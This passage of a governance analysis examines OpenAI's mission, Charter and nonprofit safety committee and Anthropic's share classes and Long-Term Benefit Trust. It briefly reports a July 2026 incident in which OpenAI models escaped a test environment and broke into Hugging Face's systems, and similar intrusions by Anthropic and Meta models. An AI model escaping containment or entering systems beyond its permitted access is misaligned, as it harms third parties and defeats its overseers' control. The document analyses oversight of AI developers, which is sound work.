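A breach of the mission is much harder to define. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which work counts or who decides when a system meets the definition. Nobody can check whether AGI benefits all of humanity until it exists, so until then directors can defend almost any release as a step towards that goal. If a model helped criminals break into hospitals, directors could argue that its revenue pays for research that will cure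 diseases.

OpenAI's mission weakens a common argument for launching early, which is that the company must stay ahead. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. A director who makes this argument therefore has to explain why humanity is better off if OpenAI gets there first. OpenAI's answer is in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, where it argues that it must be at the cutting edge because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

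### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter is a page on the company's website, not its certificate of incorporation, which lawyers also call a charter. OpenAI writes there that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but the directors of its business owe members of the public no such duty under the public benefit corporation statute. The nonprofit's directors do owe a duty to the mission and the public, under the agreements OpenAI made with the two attorneys general so that its restructuring could go ahead.

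The Charter also contains a promise far more specific than the mission. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

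Outsiders might recognise a breach of this promise if, for example, OpenAI kept competing when its board knew that a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within 18 months. An auditor could compare that decision with the text. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful enough, shares its values and is close enough to AGI, and the word "typical" leaves it free to choose another trigger. The promise also applies only if the rival is on course to build AGI before OpenAI does, so OpenAI's leaders don't have to step aside while they believe they are ahead. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

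It is also unclear whether OpenAI still means to keep the promise. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* and left the promise out. In the closest passage, he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on the company's website in September. The agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI to publish the Charter and, as Not For Private Gain read them, to adopt it as the principles for carrying out its mission. If that reading is right, Altman's blog post could not cancel the promise.

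A duty to publish a promise is still weaker than a duty to keep it, and the list of changes that need the nonprofit's written approval does not mention the Charter. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report and describe how it is preparing to keep it. An auditor with access to the company could start with a simpler request for any record of someone at OpenAI assessing whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind meets the conditions. If nobody has ever made that assessment, OpenAI is not putting the promise into practice.

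OpenAI once gave the clause more prominence. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company presented the clause and a cap on investors' returns as among the ways its structure gave it the right incentives. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap.

### Anthropic's purpose and Google's motto

Anthropic's purpose is part of its certificate of incorporation, and outsiders can obtain earlier versions. Willison (2026) compared copies that Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, had obtained from the State of Delaware. In 2021 the company's stated benefit was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. The newer wording makes it easier for directors to consider distant dangers, but also to excuse present harm by pointing to distant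 gains.

The change also shows that a company can rewrite its purpose even when that purpose is in its certificate. Under Delaware's general rule, the board proposes an amendment and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If the general rule covers the purpose clause, the board and the founders could change the clause without any other shareholder's support.

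Anthropic's "responsible development" is easier to audit than OpenAI's mission because it describes how the company behaves, while OpenAI's mission describes an outcome for the world that may be years away. An auditor can assess Anthropic's behavior today, perhaps by comparing its precautions with those of other careful developers. But Anthropic does not define "responsible" in the clause. And, as is usual for a public benefit corporation, only investors with large enough holdings can sue to enforce the purpose, and the board chooses how to measure progress toward it.

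Google's motto in 2004, "Don't be evil", is the usual example of an unenforceable promise. The company featured it prominently in the prospectus for its stock market listing that year. As Ortutay notes, the motto was not legally binding, and critics have accused Google of abandoning it. Investors can sue over false statements of fact in a prospectus, but the motto made no factual claim that a court could check.

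A breach of Google's motto, "Don't be evil", would be at least as easy to recognise as a breach of OpenAI's mission. Most people could name something a search company might do that they would call evil, but would struggle to say when AGI had failed to benefit all of humanity. The motto failed as a commitment because nobody had the power to enforce it.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's duty to balance shareholders' interests with its purpose "a bigger deal" than Google's motto or OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The comparison is fair for Google but doubtful for OpenAI, because OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation and has a stricter rule for safety decisions than Anthropic does.

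### Did OpenAI remove "safely" from its mission?

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, reported in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* that the word "safely" was missing from the mission statement in the OpenAI nonprofit's 2024 tax return, which became public in November 2025. Fortune (2026) added that the word had been in every previous filing. The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by critics, listed its removal among the company's failings.

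Willison extracted the mission line from each year's return, which makes it possible to check.

| Tax year | Mission line in the return |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build "safe AI technology"; share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018 | Drops the part about open sharing and working within a larger community |
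| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence: to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

Fortune was wrong about the word "safely", which was in the mission line only in 2022 and 2023. It was closer to the truth about the substance, because every earlier version mentioned safe AI technology and the 2024 version does not mention safety.

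OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still refers elsewhere to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and describes how the nonprofit set up its safety committee. The mission statement in the return is the sentence from the 2018 Charter without the definition of AGI, so OpenAI did not write a new mission for the return. The sentence also appears in Altman's principles, in the policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June, and on the OpenAI Foundation's website.

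Someone may have innocently replaced an old text on a tax form with the wording that OpenAI already used elsewhere. But the timing raises the possibility of a less innocent explanation, because Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring made the mission the only thing that directors may consider in safety decisions. The returns don't show which explanation is right, but drafts and emails might.

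Removing "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement somewhat changes what a critic would have to prove. Under the old wording, a critic could concede that a release had done more good than harm and still argue that OpenAI had acted recklessly. Now the critic has to show that the release left humanity worse off overall.

The loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may matter more, because that phrase dealt directly with the conflict between money and the mission. In the milder Charter, OpenAI expects to need substantial resources and promises to work to minimise conflicts of interest that could get in the way of benefiting everyone. Altman's principles do not mention such conflicts. The rule in the company's certificate that keeps shareholders' interests out of safety decisions now partly replaces the old phrase, but it does not cover decisions that OpenAI classes as something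 other than safety, such as prices or which customers to serve.

### Should a mission be more precise?

Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's arrangements give the company wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Kreps, the Cornell researcher, sees a problem even if everyone is honest. People in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity", she said, and someone surrounded by that belief might not ask the right questions. A developer could sincerely report its number of users as evidence of public benefit and never think to count the people its models had harmed.

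The usual argument against a precise mission is that it would soon be out of date. Altman comes close to this argument when he writes that OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions as it learns. He gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing in full, and calls the worry misplaced in retrospect.

On its 2016 tax return, OpenAI's nonprofit said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. By 2018 it had dropped this from the return's mission statement, and it wrote in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. If its certificate of incorporation had bound it to openness, the directors might have had to choose between violating the certificate and publishing the details of a dangerous model.

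This is a good reason not to write technical assumptions into a certificate, but a company can still be precise about procedure. A rule against releasing a model over the safety committee's objection would not become outdated as models improve. The technical details can go into a safety framework, the policy on dangerous capabilities that developers expect to revise.

A company that wants room to adapt can still be open about what it changes. Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but in the same post he did not mention the Charter or explain why the new principles omitted the promise to step aside.

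### The same words and different conduct

Kreps told Ortutay that the real test of a public benefit comes if it gets costly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The mission and the rule about safety decisions were in force throughout. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The group rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule.

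Outsiders can identify only a potential breach, because the published texts are consistent with both an engineer's honest misjudgement and a deliberate choice to protect a deadline. To establish an actual breach, an auditor would have to know who decided to carry on, whether any director heard about it, and whether anyone brought up costs or a launch date.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, after staff accidentally left the models without proper isolation. Anthropic has a public benefit purpose in its certificate, while Meta is an ordinary for-profit company. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious, although OpenAI has the strictest written rule about safety decisions. Ranking the three companies by their founding documents would not have predicted which had the worst incident, but a handful of incidents can't prove that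 wording makes no difference.

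## Who controls OpenAI and who can stop a release

OpenAI's nonprofit parent controls the company, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required both powers before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves.

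### How OpenAI got its present structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first cap was 100 times the investment, and by 2023 OpenAI allowed it to rise by 20% a year, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit funded causes such as health care and education. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after protests from former employees, campaigners and its co-founder Elon Musk, and pressure from the two attorneys general. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, which removed the cap but left the nonprofit in control of the new PBC.

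The attorneys general had a say because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from the campaign Not For Private Gain, which compares the old structure, the abandoned plan and the result.

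| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appointment of directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
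| What is its financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

### The nonprofit's special shares

The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, through its Class N shares, under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The company's certificate of incorporation also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit used its 26% of the ordinary shares to protect a director, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to go against that director, assuming each share carries one vote. The nonprofit would also choose the replacement. Investors therefore have little chance of taking over the board this way, although the possibility of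 removal might make a director more reluctant to defy them.

Six kinds of change need the nonprofit's written approval, including a new mission, new governance guidelines, a sale of the company, and new shares that can vote on directors. The nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, but not of new governance guidelines. The two boards could therefore rewrite those guidelines without telling any outsider. In California's version of the notice rule, the 21 days start only when the attorney general has all the material facts, and the office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

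The nonprofit has these rights only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control, which would give the attorneys general three weeks to decide whether to go to court.

### What the safety committee can do

OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when they make decisions on "safety and security issues". This rule does not directly bind the engineers and managers who make most day-to-day safety decisions.

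OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how the company develops and deploys its models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

It's unclear whether this approval right means that no model can go out until the committee agrees, or that a launch goes ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters because the committee's members are part-time, and an overworked committee would delay a launch under the first rule but let the model through under the second. The memorandum refers only to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, and the document that gives the committee its authority, dated 15 September 2024, is not public. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested two delays.

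The committee's power to stop work inside the company is also uncertain. Halting a release is the strongest measure the memorandum mentions, but the models that broke into another company's systems in the July 2026 incident were still in testing. The committee's authority covers development as well as deployment, so its power to require safeguards ought to include stopping a dangerous test, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI interprets it that way.

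A larger problem is that OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security". The memorandum's definition is nearly circular, because the mission-only rule covers everything the committee does, while the committee's approval right covers actions relating to safety and security. Suppose OpenAI wanted to save money by shrinking the team that monitors its models for dangerous behaviour. If this counts as a safety decision, directors cannot consider the saving, and the committee has to approve. If it counts as a budget decision, directors can weigh the saving against the risk, and the committee might never hear of it. Not For Private Gain raises a similar question about OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and calls on the company to disclose whether the committee reviewed it. The campaigners also regret that the mission-only rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's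 commercial interests could easily conflict with its mission.

### Could OpenAI overrule the committee?

Suppose the committee orders OpenAI to hold back a model that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to launch. The company's board can't simply outvote the committee, because the company has agreed by contract to respect the committee's decisions. The company could argue that the launch raises no safety issue, but that would be hard to defend for a new model.

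The nonprofit's board has more options, because the committee belongs to it and boards can usually change the membership of their own committees. The memorandum requires the nonprofit to tell California's attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but not about changes to its membership. Its only rule about membership is that the chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. Altman was a member when Kolter joined in 2024, according to OpenAI, but left soon afterwards. Unless the unpublished 2024 document protects the members, the nine directors who sit on both boards have enough votes to replace them.

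Those directors would be taking a legal risk if they removed a committee member to protect a launch date. On the nonprofit's board, they owe their duty to the mission and the public, and an attorney general could sue them for breaching it. But the attorney general would have to find out first, and OpenAI could launch the model long before a court ruled.

### Directors with two roles

The nine shared directors face the sharpest conflict when the nonprofit has to decide whether the company's board has failed, because they would be judging themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire directors is "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. That power would mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

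The overlap has an advantage in that the shared directors already attend the company's board meetings, whereas a separate nonprofit board would depend on the company for its information. An auditor might therefore prefer a mixed board to a separate one, but want more than two of its eleven directors to sit only on the nonprofit's board.

The attorneys general dealt with the conflict partly by requiring annual training on the directors' different duties. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer give the training, so a company employee helps teach directors when to put the nonprofit first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the nonprofit has its own lawyers to advise it when the two boards disagree.

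Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run banks that OpenAI features on its website as customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners", according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The *Report Card* also states that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

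These ties create different incentives. A bank wants better models, but it would also suffer if one of them helped criminals break into banks. An investor in a chip supplier has a simpler incentive, because a developer that slows its training needs fewer chips.

The memorandum requires a majority of the company's board to be independent, meaning they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the board itself decides which relationships count. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI can easily meet the requirement if the board is lenient about the other directors' business ties.

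### The nonprofit's own financial interest

Even a director with no ties to the company has a reason to think about its share price, because the nonprofit owns OpenAI shares. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. If an expensive delay reduced the value of its shares by 10%, the nonprofit would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025.

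The nonprofit also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when the public might need caution, and that it could influence the committee's decisions on releases.

The mission-only rule should exclude this consideration, because the nonprofit is a shareholder and directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. A director could reply that money for the nonprofit pays for medical research and other work that serves the mission. The memorandum doesn't address this argument, which would let directors count profit as a benefit to humanity.

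### Does the committee have any staff?

OpenAI has thousands of employees, while the SSC consists of part-time directors. To question a risk report properly, the directors need people who can read the test results, repeat some of the tests and interview staff. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help with this work, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive.

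The memorandum gives the nonprofit a legal right to the staff, research and models it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, the most likely reason is that the board hasn't insisted on getting them. Employees borrowed from the company would have their own conflict of interest, because they would be checking their employer's work and might later want a promotion there. The nonprofit could afford to hire its own staff instead.

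Taylor's testimony in the 2026 *Musk v. Altman* trial suggests that the nonprofit's leaders may see its job differently from the attorneys general, who gave it an oversight role because they did not want to rely on the company alone. A lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor answered that the company does AI research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, so this doesn't prove he thinks the nonprofit has no oversight role.

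An auditor could settle much of this by reading documents that OpenAI has not published. They include the 2024 document on the committee's authority, the contract that sets out its approval right, the agreement on staff and resources, and the conflict of interest policy. California's attorney general is entitled to the approval contract and to notice of material amendments, so at least one outside authority should know the contract's terms.

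### The case for the agreements and the case against

The attorneys general present the agreements as preserving nonprofit control. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Her office spent a year on its review and hired the investment bank Moelis to check the financial terms. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". He also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California, where it accounts for thousands of jobs, according to the memorandum.

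OpenAI says that the nonprofit appoints every director of the company and can replace them "at any time". The OpenAI Foundation says its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

Not For Private Gain agrees that the result is a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still considers it contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. The nonprofit used to control the whole business and had the right to decide what happened to AGI. It could have chosen not to sell AGI because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded it, but those rights no longer exclude AGI.

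Both sides consider the result better than the plan the attorneys general stopped, but they disagree about whether it protects the mission well enough. The old structure was stronger on paper, but it failed in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and could not keep him out. Under the new structure, the attorneys general have 20 specific commitments to enforce and regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. Previously, they had to wait for evidence that directors had broken a general duty. OpenAI can't cancel the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

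How much regular meetings help depends on what officials ask. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require written records, made at the time, of how the committee reached important decisions. Without them, an official who asks a year later whether money influenced a launch would have to rely on the directors' memories.

### The two conditions due in October 2026

OpenAI needed a second director, besides Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The word "current" in California's memorandum left it unclear whether a new director counts. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the condition more simply, as at least two nonprofit directors who do not serve on the company's board. OpenAI has met that condition, and Delaware's description makes it less plausible that California's text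 excludes new directors.

Christiano also joined the SSC. OpenAI made him an observer on the company's board, though the memorandum guarantees observer rights only to the committee's chair. He led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He now advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI.

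Christiano seems willing to disagree with OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years at 15%, and wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His expertise should help the committee question technical evidence, but he is another part-time member and cannot replace a staff.

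The other condition was the first annual report on OpenAI's progress toward its mission, which Not For Private Gain expected around late October 2026. There was still no public sign of the report in early December, but it is too early to conclude that OpenAI broke its promise. The company may have published the report without attracting attention, and the memorandum sets no date for the first one, though the natural reading is a year after the restructuring.

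The company will write this report and choose what to measure, and nobody outside has to check it. A report about new users and scientific discoveries could satisfy the memorandum while revealing nothing about control. Not For Private Gain has therefore asked for specific information, such as the committee's staff numbers and budget, when it delayed a release, and what it heard about the events that led to the July incident. The campaigners also want to know which directors OpenAI counts as independent and by what standard, and an auditor could ask for all the same information.

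### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Days later, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that in September the company ruled out listing that year, citing AI safety. It could still list in 2027.

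A stock market listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the Class N shares would keep their powers unless someone changed them. The nonprofit would have to approve most new shares that can vote on directors. The memorandum makes an exception for Class B shares, which the company can issue to pay for acquisitions, but doesn't specify what votes they carry. The attorneys general would get 21 days' notice only if the listing involved a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

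Selling new shares would dilute the nonprofit's 26% stake in OpenAI. If the stake fell to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their own votes to remove a director the nonprofit supported, compared with 90% now. The nonprofit would need more than a third of all votes to block a removal on its own.

Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive a listing. The committee's rights need particular attention because they come from a contract with the present company. If OpenAI reorganised and listed a new parent company, its lawyers would have to make sure the contract covered the new parent too.

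Before selling shares to the public, OpenAI would have to file its certificate and its most important contracts with the US securities regulator. The contract setting out the committee's approval right would probably be among them, and outsiders could then check whether OpenAI can release a model before the committee approves it.

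## Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its seven co-founders share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders can decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on. People who bought shares when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 can't outvote either group. None of the known trustees sits on Anthropic's board, so the trust avoids the overlap that weakens OpenAI's nonprofit. But Anthropic's rules are less clear than OpenAI's about who can halt a release.

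### The five classes of shares

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes five classes of common stock. Two carry economic rights, meaning a claim on dividends and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. The other three carry only votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | General matters, at one vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
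| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including directors the trust doesn't elect | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

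The founders' share of the company is much smaller than their share of the votes. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. Their voting majority comes from the Class F share, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock.

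Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* cites Reuters reporters who, before the listing, expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, one founder's shares would be worth about $21 billion, and the founder would keep about $4 billion after the gift. The pledge reduces what a founder gains from a profitable launch, but the remaining sum is still large. Giving away shares doesn't reduce a founder's say over the Class F vote, so the founders' power doesn't depend on having money at risk.

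Amazon and Google can't use their Class N shares to vote out a director. If they sell the shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become voting Class A shares, but their votes are part of the 49.9% that all Class A holders share.

### How the trust works

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with" Anthropic. This consultation could be a formality or could give Anthropic an informal veto, depending on how the two sides behave.

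In late October 2026, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees like these may be good at choosing capable directors, but they would need outside advice to judge whether those directors had misread a technical risk.

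When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, the trust could elect only one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three with time or as the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust now has the right to elect four of seven directors but, as Sharma points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), the charter requires additional approval for one of those seats. If that approval must come from the founders or other directors, the trust can freely fill only three seats, less than a majority.

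The trust has also been slow to use its power. According to loops, the seat that was vacant shortly before the listing had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026.

Anthropic has to tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. Before the listing, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The notice gives the trustees time to press their directors to object, or to replace directors who won't, but it doesn't give them a veto.

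Until October 2026, outsiders could not verify most of this because the agreement that governs the trust was secret. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz, still described the trust as opaque four days before the prospectus came out. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic then filed 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement and an agreement with the founders. An auditor can now read the rules, but not the record of how trustees have applied them.

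Few outsiders can enforce those rules. According to Sharma, to do so, shareholders must together hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a full year, and keep that much until the lawsuit ends. The Class F share and any shares trustees own don't count towards the total. Even if the relevant shares made up only half of a $1.5 trillion company, a tenth of them would cost $75 billion. Shareholders need only $2 million in shares to sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose. The trustees, the company and Founder LLC can also enforce the trust agreement, but they are the parties an outsider would most likely want to challenge.

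### Working the votes through

If shareholders have 1,000 votes in total on a general matter, Founder LLC has 501 through its Class F share, and all the Class A holders together have 499.

If the founders nominated someone for one of the three board seats outside the trust's control and every public shareholder objected, their candidate would still win by at least 501 votes to 499. The real margin would be wider because the founders also own Class A shares, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

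The public has more influence when the founders disagree. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a candidate, three oppose and one abstains. If the candidate gets 60% of the Class A votes, they also get 60% of the Class F votes, so the public has in effect decided the election. This should be rare while all seven founders remain, because a yes-or-no vote among seven people produces a majority unless someone abstains. It becomes more likely if one founder leaves, because the other six could split evenly.

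As founders leave, fewer of them are needed to control the company. Today four founders who agree can direct 50.1% of the votes. The Class F share lasts until Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three were left, any two could direct the same 50.1%, however few shares they owned.

Once the Class F share lapses, Class A holders have all the general votes and elect the directors outside the trust's seats. The board is also staggered, with three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. Companies adopted staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, and most large American companies have since abandoned them. If each group included one of the three shareholder-elected seats, investors would need three annual elections to replace all three directors, and the trust's four directors could still outvote the replacements. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to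 run Anthropic after enough founders leave.

### Overruling the trust

Anthropic has never made its Long-Term Benefit Trust impossible to change. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Earlier reports put the threshold at 85% of the votes. The company's lawyers could defend this rule as a safeguard against trustees who behaved badly, but critics worried that investors could use it to remove a trust that cost them money.

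That figure seems to be out of date. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits other reports on the employees' Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reported that they vote on specified protections. An auditor should use the rule that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and take the exact thresholds from the charter and trust agreement that Anthropic filed.

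The change affects who can defend the trust. If an 85% rule applied to today's 1,000 votes, the founders would need 349 of the 499 Class A votes in addition to their own 501, so public investors with just over 150 votes could save the trust by opposing them. Under the new rule, employees hold that blocking power and public investors apparently have none.

Suppose the trust's four directors dismiss Dario Amodei because he insists on launching a model they consider dangerous. The other founders support him and ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees would have a vote, whereas OpenAI's could only threaten to leave when they wanted Altman back.

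Employees might use their votes either way. Many may have joined because of the company's reputation for caution, and they could side with the trust against a reckless founder. But they also own shares whose value may depend on the launch, and they know the founders far better than the trustees. According to Rijo, employees who go to work for a rival lose their Class E shares, so someone who resigns in protest to join one can't also vote. How employees would behave is probably the most important unknown in the structure, and it can't be learned from the share documents.

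The Class E vote may also protect the company's mission from changes by its founders. If the purpose clause in Anthropic's certificate is among the protections that employees vote on, the board and the founders would need employees' support to rewrite it. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

### The safety and risk committee

The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board had two members in October 2026: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to owe their seats to the trust rather than to the founders' votes. Narasimhan's experience is relevant, since drug companies also have to decide when a product is safe enough to sell. But he also has Novartis to run, and neither man has a background in AI research.

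According to Sharma's summary of the prospectus, the committee "helps oversee" the safety and security of Anthropic's models. Its internal rules might let it halt a release, as OpenAI's committee can, but an auditor can't tell this from its name.

Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, because the trust elects most of its board. Such companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors and set governance policy. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its committee. Her seat matters less than it might at another company, because the trust chooses the majority of the board itself and the founders' votes would decide the other three seats. It could still matter if the committee suggests candidates to the trust or decides how the board evaluates the chief executive.

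### Why the warnings to investors matter

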